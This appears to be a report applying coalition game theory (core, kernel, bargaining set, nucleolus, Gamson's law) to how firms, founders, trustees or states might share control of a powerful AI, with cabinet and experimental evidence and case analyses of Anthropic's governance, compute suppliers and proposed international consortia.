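| A and C | A 15, C 5 | 10 each |
| B and C | B 14.5, C 5.5 | 10 each |
| All three | A 9, B 8, C 3 | 6.7 each |

Gamson's law also predicts which party will be left out, which the bargaining set and the kernel can't do here. B gets more with C than with A, and C gets slightly more with B than with A, so the law predicts that B and C will govern together. In general, it predicts the majority coalition with the fewest seats. But its division between B and C is not in the bargaining set, because C could outbid B for A's support.

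### Twelve European countries, 1945 to 1983

Schofield and Laver (1983), in *Bargaining Theory and Portfolio Payoffs in European Coalition Governments 1945-1983*, compared the three theories on 134 coalition governments in twelve countries. They counted each party in each government as one case, for a total of 406. They left out minority coalitions because the theories assume that the coalition can win.

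The study used Schofield's stricter version of the bargaining set, in which one party can object against a whole group of partners. Some governments had no division that passed this test, so the study used an approximation for them. When several divisions passed, it used one near the middle.

They measured how much of the variation in the number of ministries each theory explained, first by fitting the best straight line through the data, which corrects for any consistent bias in a theory, and then by taking the theory's predictions at face value.

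| Theory | Explained by the best line | Explained at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamson's law | 90% | 84% |
| Bargaining set | 77% | 74% |
| Kernel | 53% | 40% |

Gamson's law was the best predictor overall. When Schofield and Laver combined it with the kernel and the bargaining set, the kernel added nothing, but the bargaining set still improved the predictions a little.

All three theories predicted too many ministries for large parties and too few for small ones. Gamson's law did especially badly for parties that ranked third or lower in their coalition, explaining only 19 per cent of the variation, compared with 58 per cent for the bargaining set.

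In Belgium in 1958, the Christian Social Party, with 104 of 212 seats, governed with the Liberals, who had 21. Dividing the 19 ministries in proportion to seats, as Gamson's law predicts, would have given the Liberals 3.2, but they got 6. Each party could have formed a majority without the other, so the kernel gives each 9.5. However, the Christian Social Party needed only the Socialists to do so, while the Liberals needed both the Socialists and the Communists.

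Suppose the Christian Social Party held 14 of the 19 ministries and its partner, the Liberals, held five. The Liberals could propose a new government in which they took six, the Socialists seven and the Communists six. The Christian Social Party couldn't match either offer, because it could give another party only five ministries while keeping its 14. If the Liberals had six ministries, the Christian Social Party could match at least one of the offers in any such proposal. Schofield and Laver therefore predict 13 ministries for the Christian Social Party and six for the Liberals, which was the actual division.

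The better theory varied by country:

| Better theory | Countries | Effective number of parties | Average life of a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamson's law | Austria, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Norway | 2.2 to 3.8 | 36 to 43 months |
| Bargaining set | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Sweden | 3.4 to 5.8 | 14 to 34 months |
| Neither clearly | Italy, Netherlands | 3.4 and 5.4 | 13 and 29 months |

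The effective number of parties gives small parties less weight than large ones. In Germany, Gamson's law explained 96 per cent of the variation, while the bargaining set explained 39 per cent. But Denmark, Ireland, Norway and Sweden together had only 13 of the 134 coalitions, so their places in the table are uncertain.

Gamson's law therefore worked best in the countries with few parties, where bargaining most resembles the majority game. Schofield and Laver suggest two explanations, both of which fit the data. Where any two of three parties can govern, the parties can see that no deal is safe, so they may adopt proportional shares as a norm to end the bargaining. Alternatively, parties in these countries may care more about policy than about ministries, and divide the ministries by seat share because it is simple.

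### Weighing ministries and measuring shares

A simple count treats the finance ministry and a minor ministry as equal, so it can understate the share of a party that takes fewer but more important ministries. In studies published in 2001 and 2006, Paul Warwick and James Druckman weighted ministries by their perceived importance and still found that parties' shares were roughly in line with their seats. Cutler, De Marchi and colleagues (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*, report that this proportionality has held up even when researchers gave ministries very different weights.

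The most recent large study suggests that the link between a party's seats and its ministries is weaker than earlier work implied. In *Refining Gamson*, Martin and Vanberg (2026) analysed 910 parties in 308 governments in 16 democracies. With the usual method, a party whose share of the government's seats was 10 percentage points larger got about 8 points more of the ministries. But that method treats each party's share as a separate number, although the shares in a government must add up to 1. Martin and Vanberg instead compared the ratios between parties' shares. In simulations with a known answer, their method recovered it, while the usual one tended to overstate proportionality in lopsided governments.

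They estimate that a party with three times as many seats as its only partner gets about 2.2 times as many ministries. If A and C govern together in the example, A gets about 69 per cent of the ministries, compared with 75 per cent under Gamson's law and 50 per cent under the bargaining set and the kernel. The strength of the link between seats and ministries also varied between governments, which Martin and Vanberg's earlier analysis of the same data had missed. This variation alone would put A's share between roughly 62 and 74 per cent in most governments.

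Most research on the subject has used the same 14 countries in postwar Western Europe. Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025), in *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation*, compared 344 coalition governments from those countries with three other groups:

- 476 postwar governments, mostly in other parts of the world
- 285 governments in Europe between the world wars
- 111 governments in Indian states

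In all three groups, the prime minister's party got more ministries than its seats would predict. In the usual 14 countries, it got slightly fewer or about as many as predicted, depending on the method. A forecast based only on postwar Western Europe may therefore underestimate what the party leading a coalition can get.

### Seats in the laboratory

Researchers can't easily separate the effects of seats and bargaining power in cabinet data, because parties with more seats usually have more possible partners. In an experiment, they can change how many votes each player has while keeping the winning coalitions the same.

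In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003), groups of three divided 30 dollars. In one version, each participant had 33 votes. In others, two participants had 45 votes and the third had 9, but any two could still pass a proposal. The computer chose one participant's proposal, the group voted on it, and the process started again if the proposal failed.

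Experienced proposers kept an average of 55 per cent in two-person agreements when votes were equal. With unequal votes they kept 52 or 55 per cent, depending on how often the computer chose the larger players' proposals. Gamson's law predicts averages of 62 and 78 per cent for the two unequal-vote cases. Participants with 9 votes did not settle for small shares, because their votes were as useful to a partner as anyone else's.

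In *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004) then tested the law under conditions more favourable to it. Two participants had two votes each and the third had one, and they took turns demanding part of 50 dollars. In one version, a participant with two votes took home only half of what those votes won, as if sharing it with a colleague. Equal take-home pay would mean dividing the money two to one, as Gamson's law predicts. At first, participants with one vote got 42 per cent on average in two-person coalitions. With experience this rose to 46 per cent, and in the last five rounds none of them got a share closer to a third than to a half.

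Part of the contrast with cabinets may come from the statistical method. In the 2003 paper, Fréchette and colleagues simulated players who always gave two-thirds to the proposer, regardless of how many votes each player had. Players with more votes were more likely to propose. When the researchers ran the regression normally used to study cabinets on these results, they found a clear link between votes and shares, although the players never divided anything in proportion to votes.

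The simulation explains only some of the cabinet evidence. The slope of its line was 0.40, about half the 0.79 that Martin and Vanberg obtained for real governments with a similar regression. If large parties did well because they propose, the prime minister's party should also get a bonus, and in postwar Western Europe it generally doesn't. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that seats track bargaining power more closely when there are many parties, but this can't explain why Gamson's law fit best in the countries with few parties.

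In the example, the experiments therefore suggest roughly equal shares for A and C, while the cabinet data suggest about 69 per cent for A. Whether a consortium would divide control more like the experimental subjects or more like cabinets depends on why coalition parties divide ministries roughly in proportion to their seats.

### Would the same conditions hold for an AI?

Parties in a parliament deal with one another for decades, so if proportional shares are a norm, a party that demands half the ministries for a quarter of the seats may struggle to find partners after the next election. Firms that renegotiate control of a commercial AI every year could maintain a similar norm. The norm would have little effect on a single decision that the losers can't reverse.

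The threat of removal by a later vote can't be the whole explanation. Every country and state in the study by Bormann and colleagues had a vote of no confidence, yet in most of them the prime minister's party got a bonus. Bormann and colleagues don't explain the difference. A later vote also protects an AI's holders only while the majority in command can't use the AI to prevent that vote.

Another explanation, in Cox's *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* (2021), assumes that any group that could deprive the government of its majority, including a faction within a party, must have a place in the negotiations. In the example, A and C together have 60 seats, and any ten members could bring down their government by withdrawing. If ten members of A can demand as much as ten members of C, A's 45 members get three times as much as C's 15, as Gamson's law predicts.

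Firms usually cast all their votes as one block. A firm with 45 votes then has no factions to satisfy separately, and its partner has no reason to give it more control for votes beyond those needed to win. Proportional shares would be more likely in a consortium where each large member is itself an alliance, such as a group of states whose governments can withdraw individually.

Ministries also let parties divide control without agreeing on everything. A party that cares most about farming can take the agriculture ministry and leave defence to its partner. Holders of an AI could divide its uses in the same way, with one directing medical research and another industrial design, if these uses don't compete for the same computing power. They couldn't do this if they had to give the AI a single objective.

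Proportional shares also require a measure of contribution that everyone accepts. An election settles how many seats each party has before bargaining starts, but the holders of an AI may contribute money, chips, data or engineers, and each has reason to prefer a measure that gives its own contribution more weight. A founding contract could fix the measure, for example by assigning votes according to investment. But the experiments suggest that if any two holders can still control the AI together, the smallest will eventually notice that its vote is worth as much as the others'.

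## Which arrangements for joint control of AI have an empty core?

The voting rule determines whether a small holder's vote is worth as much as a large holder's, and anyone with the founding documents can check this by hand. We searched the literature and found no published work that applies stable sets, the bargaining set or the kernel to control of an AI. The closest studies, such as the one by Guo and colleagues on coalitions among language models, treat AI systems as the players, whereas here the players divide control of an AI. Our conclusions about particular arrangements are therefore inferences from their published rules.

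### A test in four steps

1. List the holders and their votes for one kind of decision. A company or consortium may have several bodies with different rules, and each needs its own list.
2. Find the minimal winning coalitions.
3. Remove each holder in turn and check whether the others can still win. If they can't, that holder has a veto and the core is not empty.
4. If nobody has a veto, ask whether winning the vote would in practice give the winners command of the AI and let them keep the benefits.

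With weighted votes, step 3 takes one subtraction. If a decision needs q votes out of 100, any holder with more than 100 − q votes has a veto.

Step 4 also has a numerical version when the holders are equal. It extends the two-thirds limit for three holders to larger groups. Suppose any k of n holders can win, but a winning group that leaves somebody out can earn only a fraction a of what all n could earn together. By the same averaging argument, the core is empty exactly when a is greater than k/n.

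| Votes needed | The core is empty if winners can secure more than |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 4 of 7 | 57% |
| 5 of 7 | 71% |

### Anthropic's shareholders and directors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two special shares in its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect a majority of the board. The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share gives its holder any of the profits.

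In a general shareholder vote, Founder LLC can win alone, and the other shareholders cannot win without it. Because Founder LLC has a veto, the core is not empty and gives Founder LLC whatever is at stake.

According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the trust will elect four of the board's seven directors and the shareholders will elect the other three. If the trust's four directors vote together, they have a majority.

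A vacant seat can change this. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board as it stood on 7 October, before the listing, when the trust had left one of its seats vacant and the CEO could break ties.

| Who elected the directors | Votes on the board |
|---|---|
| The trust | 3 |
| Common shareholders | 2, including the CEO, who breaks ties |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 |

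The trust's directors could form a majority with either of the other two groups. Those two groups together had three votes against the trust's three, and the CEO could break the tie in their favour. If each group voted as a block, any two could therefore outvote the third, as in the three-player majority game, whose core is empty. Filling the vacant seat would give the trust's directors four of the seven votes, a majority on their own, and the core would no longer be empty.

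After the listing, the founders' votes will decide all three of the other seats. If the CEO can still break ties and the trust has only three directors in place, the three directors elected by the founders' votes could win every tied vote. The trust can prevent this by filling its vacant seat.

These calculations assume that each group of directors votes as a bloc. But directors must weigh the interests of shareholders, other affected people and the company's stated public benefit, so they may not vote as the people who elected them would like.

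### The seven founders and the trustees

The core is empty inside Founder LLC. A majority of its seven members directs its vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so any four founders control it. There are 35 such groups, and no founder belongs to all of them. Satisfying every group would take 7/4 of whatever the founders are dividing.

The list of members has to come from the documents, because job titles can mislead. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say over the share. The founders may also name successors in confidence, so outsiders may not know who the future holders are.

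Losing members wouldn't make the founders' votes stable. A majority is four of six, three of five, three of four or two of three, so no founder would have a veto while at least three remained. With two left, each would have one, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days.

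The founders have less to fight over than the three firms in the majority game. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, and four founders can't use the company's special share to take the others' money. But those four can choose three directors against the wishes of the other three founders.

Lichtenberg also reports that if no majority of the founders agrees, the special share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Four founders who join forces therefore gain only the difference between their choice and the public's, which may be small. The empty core means only that the voting rule can't stop four founders from overriding the other three. It doesn't mean that they will quarrel, and the seven have stayed together since they founded the company.

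The trust has five seats, four of them filled. If the trustees decide by simple majority, any three can win and none has a veto. The trustees choose directors and have no financial stake in the company, so their decision is closer to choosing one policy from a list than to dividing a prize. If at most three candidates compete for a board seat, at least one is sure to be unbeaten. Once a fifth trustee joins, that is guaranteed only with at most two candidates.

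A supermajority of investors may be able to terminate the trust arrangement, according to a Fortune (2026) report that predates the public filing. If the founders' special share counts towards that supermajority, the founders have a veto, because everyone else together has only 49.9 per cent of the votes. At a threshold of 75 per cent, for example, the founders would need about half of the remaining votes to end the trust. The number they need depends on the actual threshold, which should be in the trust agreement that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists among the filing's exhibits.

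None of these votes gives anyone direct command of Claude. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust and the founders choose directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to train and deploy the model. A coalition that wins a vote would have to work through all of these people to change what the AI does, so assuming that the winners take everything is far too strong for this company.

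### Who has the hardware

A list of votes leaves out people who can stop the AI without voting. Suppose two of three firms, A, B and C, must sign each instruction, but the AI runs only in a data centre that a fourth firm, D, owns and can switch off. Each minimal winning coalition now consists of D and two of the other firms. D has a veto, so the core is no longer empty, but its only division gives D everything.

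If one of the three signatories, A, owns the data centre and can switch off the machines, B and C can't use the AI without A, even though their two signatures are enough on paper. The majority game then becomes the game in which A has a veto, and the core gives A the whole prize.

If another firm, E, has a data centre that can also run the AI, two signatories who fall out with D can turn to E, so nobody has a veto and the core is empty again. A supply contract that D can't get out of also empties the core, because D then receives a fixed rent and is no longer a player, which leaves the three signatories in their original game.

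Anthropic's position lies between these cases because it rents much of its computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the company has committed to $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash as rent on chips. Amazon and Google supply computing power and also hold Anthropic shares, most of which carry no votes.

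These suppliers therefore have more power than a count of votes would show. But several of them compete with each other, and contracts bind them, so none looks like a permanent veto player. A supplier's threat to stop supplying the company would be strongest before the company could move its work elsewhere.

A government may have more power over an AI company than any supplier does. Forethought argues that a private AI company's home state could monitor the company and take it over by force once it became extremely powerful. If the government can only block the company's plans, it has a veto. If it can seize the AI and run it without the company's staff, it wins alone and votes inside the company don't matter.

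### Guaranteed shares and courts

Contracts often protect minority holders by guaranteeing them a minimum share. With three holders, the core stays empty unless each is guaranteed a third, which leaves nothing to vote on.

Courts can do better, depending on the remedy. Suppose A and B shut C out, C sues, and the court rules for C with probability p. If the court then shuts down the AI, A and B lose everything, so shutting C out is worth 1 − p to them on average. The core is non-empty when this is at most 2/3, so C must win at least a third of the time. When any four of seven holders can win a vote, the excluded holders must win in court at least 3/7 of the time, or about 43 per cent.

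If the court instead restores C's equal third, A and B still keep 2/3 when they lose the case. Excluding C is then worth 1 − p/3 to them, which is more than the 2/3 they get by sharing equally unless C is certain to win. A court that only restores C's share therefore does little to deter them. A court that stops the AI deters them more, but all three holders lose when it does. Both calculations assume that holders care only about their average gain.

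American company law offers a narrower protection. According to SoftwareSeni, shareholders who own 2 per cent or $2 million of the stock of a Delaware public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic uses, can sue, claiming that the directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion, so $2 million is about one part in 750,000 and a great many shareholders could bring a case. But such a case concerns the directors' duty and doesn't entitle a minority to a share of control.

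Delay is another protection. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups once the founders' special share is gone. A new majority of shareholders then couldn't vote out all the shareholder-elected directors at once. The losing side would have time to make a counteroffer, as the bargaining set and the kernel assume.

### A coalition of democracies

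Forethought's note on AGI and world government proposes that a coalition of democratic countries should build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It calls this work in progress and favours the design only to the extent that the project might become a world government. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, weighted in some way by size. Equal votes per country would give people in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of people in the United States. Votes that followed population would reward the country whose population grew fastest, and AGI might make very rapid population growth possible.

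The proposal has no weights or quota, so step 2 is impossible. But an invented example shows how much depends on them. Suppose a large state has 40 votes and four smaller states have 15 each.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Minimal winning coalitions | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | The large state and any one small state, or all four small states | Empty |
| 67 | The large state and any two small states | Everything to the large state |
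| 86 | All five states | Every division |

If 51 votes are needed, this is the apex game with four small players. When the large state forms a coalition with one small state, the kernel gives each of them half of the control. The stable set in which each state gets the same fixed share in every minimal winning coalition it joins gives the large state three-quarters. Under a two-thirds rule, any state with more than a third of the votes has a veto. If only one state has a veto, the core gives it all the control, so a country that insists on being the only one with that many votes is in effect asking for all the control.

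The ability of excluded states to do harm could also make an agreement possible. Forethought notes that countries outside a project might threaten war or withhold parts essential for making chips. In the example with 51 votes needed, satisfying every winning coalition would take 7/4 of the prize. The core is therefore non-empty if the excluded states, whichever they are, can destroy at least 3/7 of what all five states could earn together, leaving the ruling group no more than 4/7. A ruling majority would have less to fear from the states it shut out if the consortium already controlled every part of the chip supply chain.

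Forethought also recommends making the arrangement temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after some years, as the countries in the satellite consortium Intelsat agreed to do. A fixed date would let the losers negotiate again, but only if the states controlling the AI honoured it.

Much of the dispute may be over a choice the members have to share rather than something they can divide. The project's board would have final authority over the AGI's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave, and there can be only one version for all members. In the example, the 51-vote rule guarantees an unbeaten constitution only when there are two drafts to choose from. Under the 67-vote rule, at least one draft is always unbeaten, because the large state can veto any replacement for its favourite.

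### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed an open global investment model, in which private companies develop AGI under government regulation and investors around the world, including other governments, can buy their shares. The shareholders would change as shares are traded. With one vote per share and decisions by simple majority, the core is empty unless one shareholder has at least half the votes. A shareholder with more than half wins alone.

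Ordinary shares of the same class normally receive equal dividends, so a majority of shareholders can't legally keep the profits for itself. Its votes still let it decide how the company uses the AI, and that control may be worth more than the dividends if the AI is powerful enough.

Bostrom describes the model as a kind of double veto, since a project would need the support of both the company and the host government. If the company has three shareholders with equal votes, a winning coalition needs the government and any two of them. Only the government then has a veto, and the core gives it everything because it can always replace one shareholder with another. If the shareholders bind themselves to negotiate as a single company, the company and the government each have a veto, and the core allows any division between them.

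The core can also be empty when shares are divided into classes. Suppose a decision needs a majority within each of two classes, and each class has three equal shareholders. Each class can block the decision, but no single shareholder can, so the core is empty. If one class is instead a single share owned by a government, that government has a veto.

Bostrom accepts that governments could impose higher taxes on very large gains from AI, but considers rates close to 100 per cent incompatible with the model. The core does not rule out such rates when the host government is the only veto player. Shareholders would have to rely for protection on the courts, on competition between countries to host the companies, or on the government's wish to attract future investors.

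## Would any of these solutions make a good rule for sharing control?

A solution can make a good rule even if it poorly predicts what the holders of an AI will do when nobody stops them. A rule is a term that the holders write into their agreement and that somebody enforces, even when a majority would gain by breaking it. The bargaining set and the kernel, for example, can't predict which coalition will form, but a contract that lists the coalition's members has already settled that. Morelli similarly considers solutions that divide the gains within a given coalition useful for arbitration, where the coalition forms before its members bargain over shares.

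Every rule for the three-firm majority game needs an enforcer, because some pair can always gain at least a third of the prize by ignoring it. Other tests separate the rules more clearly:

- Does the rule give an answer in every game, and only one?
- Can the holders compute the answer and check it?
- Do holders in the same position get the same share?
- Can a holder gain by rearranging its votes on paper?
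- Does a holder outside the majority get anything?
- Who has to enforce the rule, and how much could a coalition gain by breaking it?

### Drawing lots among stable divisions

The symmetric stable set of the majority game contains three divisions, but a contract can apply only one at a time. The firms could draw lots to decide which pair takes control and splits the prize equally. Each firm would then have a two-thirds chance of getting half the prize, or a third of it on average. The draw treats the firms equally, but it always leaves one of them with nothing. If they repeat it every year, C will be left out one year in three on average, and has a 1 in 27 chance of being left out three years running.

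A lottery over which two firms share control needs a contract that binds all three firms both before and after the draw. Before the draw, A and B could agree to take a guaranteed half each instead of an average of a third. If the draw then puts A and B in command, C can offer A a 0.6 share to change sides. Equal thirds give every firm the same average without the risk, so the lottery makes sense mainly when two firms can share command of the AI and three can't.

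When holders have unequal votes, somebody must also choose how likely each coalition is to rule. In the apex game, where A has two votes, B, C and D have one each and three votes win, the stable set built from prices gives A 2/3 and one partner 1/3, or gives B, C and D 1/3 each. If the four possible ruling coalitions are equally likely, A expects 1/2 and each small holder 1/6. If each of A's three pairs has a chance of 1/5 and the small holders' coalition has 2/5, A expects 2/5 and each small holder 1/5. The stable set allows any odds, so A's average could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

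A lottery can also hand the AI to a small minority when the holders are themselves groups. Talamàs shows how to build a fair stable set for such holders by dividing control among the groups and then dividing each group's share among its members. Suppose three alliances, each made up of three states, share an AI. Any two alliances can command it, and any two members decide for their alliance. The method gives two alliances half of the control each, then splits each half equally between two of that alliance's members. Four states get a quarter each and the other five get nothing, although each state's average over all the draws is 1/9.

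A game may also have no fair stable set, or several. In one of Talamàs's examples, four holders divide a prize that A and B, B and C, or C and D can take together. One fair stable set always divides everything between B and C. Another gives half to C while A and B share the rest, or half to B while C and D share the rest. A and D get nothing under the first, so they would care a great deal about which one the contract adopted.

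### A charter that fixes one holder's share

A discriminatory stable set looks more like an ordinary contract. A charter might give C a tenth of the prize as a royalty for its data and let A and B divide the rest as they like. This deliberately treats equal voters unequally, so it suits holders who differ in ways their votes don't reflect.

In the original theory, C's own vote protects the royalty, because if A and B cut C out, C can win one of them over. This works only while C can still make an offer. If A and B can shut C out for good, C needs a court or some other outside enforcer.

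Enforcing the royalty still leaves the firms to divide the remaining 0.9. If C keeps its vote, A and C can join to take B's part, so the firms are playing the majority game again for a smaller prize. If C gives up its vote in return for the royalty, A and B each have a veto, and every division of the 0.9 between them is in the core. This is much like giving C non-voting shares with a fixed dividend.

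C would then have to decide how large a royalty would make up for having no vote. The theory allows any amount below 1/2. C might reasonably hold out for 1/3, its average in the lottery, because a firm without a vote can't bargain for more if the AI later proves more valuable or the others understate its profits.

### Equal thirds, if all three stay

If the contract keeps all three firms together, the bargaining set and the kernel both give each firm a third of the prize. A and B could each gain another sixth of the prize by leaving C out and splitting it equally.

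The contract must apply the kernel only to the full group. If it also used the kernel to divide the prize within smaller coalitions, firms would have a reason to leave the full group. Two of three equal firms, for example, would get 1/2 each by leaving together, instead of 1/3. In the apex game, A and one partner would get 1/2 each, instead of 2/5 for A and 1/5 for the partner in the full group.

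The bargaining set is less useful to an arbitrator. In the apex game with all four holders together, it allows A any share from 2/5 to 4/7, so the arbitrator would need another principle to choose a number. It can also give identical holders different shares, as in the example where seven of thirteen identical partners take everything. The kernel always gives the same share to holders who add the same amount to every coalition, but in some games it contains many divisions.

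### The nucleolus and the right to propose

The nucleolus, the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, avoids both problems. It gives a single answer and treats identical holders identically. It also has a useful property for a contract, called consistency. Suppose C takes its share and leaves the talks, and A and B apply the nucleolus again to what remains, on the understanding that either could still bring C back by paying it that share. They get the same shares as before, so nobody gains by reopening part of the settlement. Iñarra and colleagues describe a 1975 theorem by Sobolev that the nucleolus is the only single-answer solution that is consistent and doesn't depend on the players' names or the units of payment.

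A charter could also let the holders bargain over their shares. A randomly drawn holder would propose a split, and each rejection would lead to a new draw. The nucleolus would set each holder's chance of being drawn. *Noncooperative foundations of the nucleolus in majority games* (Montero 2006) proves that if these chances equal the nucleolus, so do the holders' average shares in equilibrium. Montero calls a measure of power with this property self-confirming.

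In the apex game, for example, the nucleolus gives A 2/5 and each small holder 1/5, and each holder's share is also its chance of proposing.

- Each holder accepts any offer at least as large as the average they expect from another draw.
- When A proposes, A pays one small holder 1/5 and keeps 4/5.
- When B proposes, B can pay A 2/5, or pay C and D 1/5 each. Both cost the same, so B is willing to choose A a third of the time.
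- A therefore proposes with a chance of 2/5 and receives an offer with a chance of 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. A's average is 2/5 × 4/5 + 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/5.

Every holder ends up in the ruling coalition three-fifths of the time. Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, compares this to a market in which prices have settled, because no holder with a positive share is more in demand than another.

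The Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount they add, lacks this property. In the apex game it gives A a share of 1/2. But if A makes half of all proposals, A averages only 2/5, because the small holders then never choose A as a partner. Montero calculates that A would have to make three-fifths of the proposals to average 1/2.

Such a charter needs less policing than fixed shares, because somebody only has to run the draw and enforce the resulting deal. But it is fair only on average. With three equal firms, the proposer keeps 2/3, one partner gets 1/3 and the third firm gets nothing.

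The nucleolus can also give nothing to a holder whose vote matters. In Montero's example, A, B, C and D have 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and five votes win. B and C need D's vote to win without A, but the nucleolus gives A, B and C 1/3 each and D nothing. This can't happen in a weighted vote where exactly one camp wins however the holders split into two. Here, neither camp wins when A and D oppose B and C, because each has four votes. If the contract let A break ties, the holders would be playing the apex game, and D's share would rise to 1/5.

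When every instruction needs A's signature and one other, the nucleolus gives A everything, as the core does. Iñarra and colleagues describe a variant by Sudhölter, the modiclus, which minimises the differences between coalitions' excesses instead of the excesses themselves. In this game it gives A 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each, which reflects the fact that B and C can together block A just as A can block them. But this division is outside the core, since A and B could take the whole prize instead of the 3/4 they have.

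### When a stronger holder gets less

Holders of an AI will keep investing in it, so a rule should not penalise them for strengthening their own coalitions, as the nucleolus can. Suppose A and B are AI developers, and C and D own data centres. A and C earn 3 together, as do B and D, while A and D earn 2, as do B and C. Any three of them earn 3, and all four earn 6. The four holders are in equivalent positions, so the nucleolus gives each of them 1.5.

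Now C expands its data centre, and A, B and C can earn 6 without D. Nothing else changes.

| Nucleolus | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C expands | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After C expands | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

C's investment makes D dispensable, so D gets nothing and would accept very little to replace C. A could earn 2 with D, and B could earn 3. To keep both developers, the group must give them at least 5 of the 6, which leaves C at most 1.

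Izquierdo and Rafels use a general version of this example in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games* to prove that the problem isn't limited to the nucleolus. With four or more players, every rule that always chooses from the bargaining set has it, which also rules out the kernel. Strengthening the group of A, B and C limits C to 1, and strengthening each of the other three-member groups limits a different holder to 1. A rule that never reduced a member's share after such an improvement would therefore have to give every holder at most 1 beforehand. The shares would then total at most 4, but the holders have 6 to divide.

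A holder who foresees this has a reason to invest less or to hide what it can do. Maschler, who helped invent both the bargaining set and the kernel, concluded that if monotonicity is essential, "the nucleolus is not a solution concept that you should recommend" (quoted by Izquierdo and Rafels).

The per capita nucleolus divides each coalition's excess by its number of members. With this change, nobody loses when only the whole group's total grows. But *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010) shows that a player can still lose when some of their coalitions improve. In its example, six players earn 10 together, any five that include player 1 earn 4, and player 1 gets 5. Then the whole group's total rises to 12, and the first five players' total rises to 8. Player 1 belongs to both groups but now gets only 86/21, or about 4.1.

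The Shapley value never penalises players in this way, but it can lie outside the core even when the core is non-empty. Some economists also doubt that the penalty is always a fault. In *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010) give a four-player example from a class of economic situations where they find it unappealing to require that nobody lose when the total grows. The penalty is a serious problem for an AI consortium whose members keep adding chips, data or staff, but it matters less where the only input is a fixed number of votes. Three holders may be able to avoid it, since Izquierdo and Rafels cite a 1998 result by Housman and Clark that, for three players, infinitely many rules both respect the core and avoid the penalty.

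### Computing and checking the answer

A rule is hard to enforce if the holders can't check whether a division follows it. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, studied how hard it is to check a division when a short description replaces the full list of what every coalition can earn. In one kind of description, each pair of players has a number, and a coalition earns the sum of the numbers for the pairs inside it. Five numbers can then give the earnings of all 16 coalitions of four players, including the empty one.

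For such games, checking that a division is in the core is co-NP-complete. One coalition that could do better proves that the division fails, but there may be no short proof that no such coalition exists. Checking the kernel is complete for the class Δ₂ᵖ, which allows a series of hard searches, such as the search for each partner's best alternative. Checking the bargaining set is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class at least as hard, because it requires finding a counterobjection to every possible objection. Computer scientists expect that no method can solve any of these problems quickly in all large cases. The Shapley value is always easy to compute in this kind of game, according to *On the complexity of cooperative solution concepts* (1994).

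None of this is an obstacle for a handful of holders, who can list every coalition. Seven holders can form 127 coalitions, and checking the kernel means comparing 21 pairs of holders, with 32 coalitions on each side. A computer can find the nucleolus by solving a short series of linear programs, which are standard optimisation problems. Thirty holders can form more than a billion coalitions, so the results could matter for a company with many large shareholders. Even there, if the only question is who wins a weighted vote, the veto test for an empty core takes one subtraction per holder.

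A small consortium would have more trouble agreeing on what each coalition could earn. The founding documents specify this for a pure vote, but the firms can dispute estimates of what two of them could earn without the third, and each has a reason to exaggerate how good its own alternatives are.

### Splitting and merging votes

Holders can also change their shares by reorganising. Suppose A, B and C have two votes each, and C transfers one of its votes to a subsidiary that signs separately. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2011) use this example in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* to show that splitting can raise a player's Shapley value, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how many votes are needed. The player's share under the nucleolus changes in the same direction, but it falls further when five votes are needed. The table gives the combined share of C and its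 subsidiary, which was 1/3 before the split in every case.

| Votes needed out of 6 | Nucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When all six votes are needed, the split increases the number of holders with a veto from three to four, and the nucleolus divides the prize equally among them. When five are enough, A and B still have vetoes, but the group needs only one of C and the subsidiary, so neither has a veto and the nucleolus gives them nothing.

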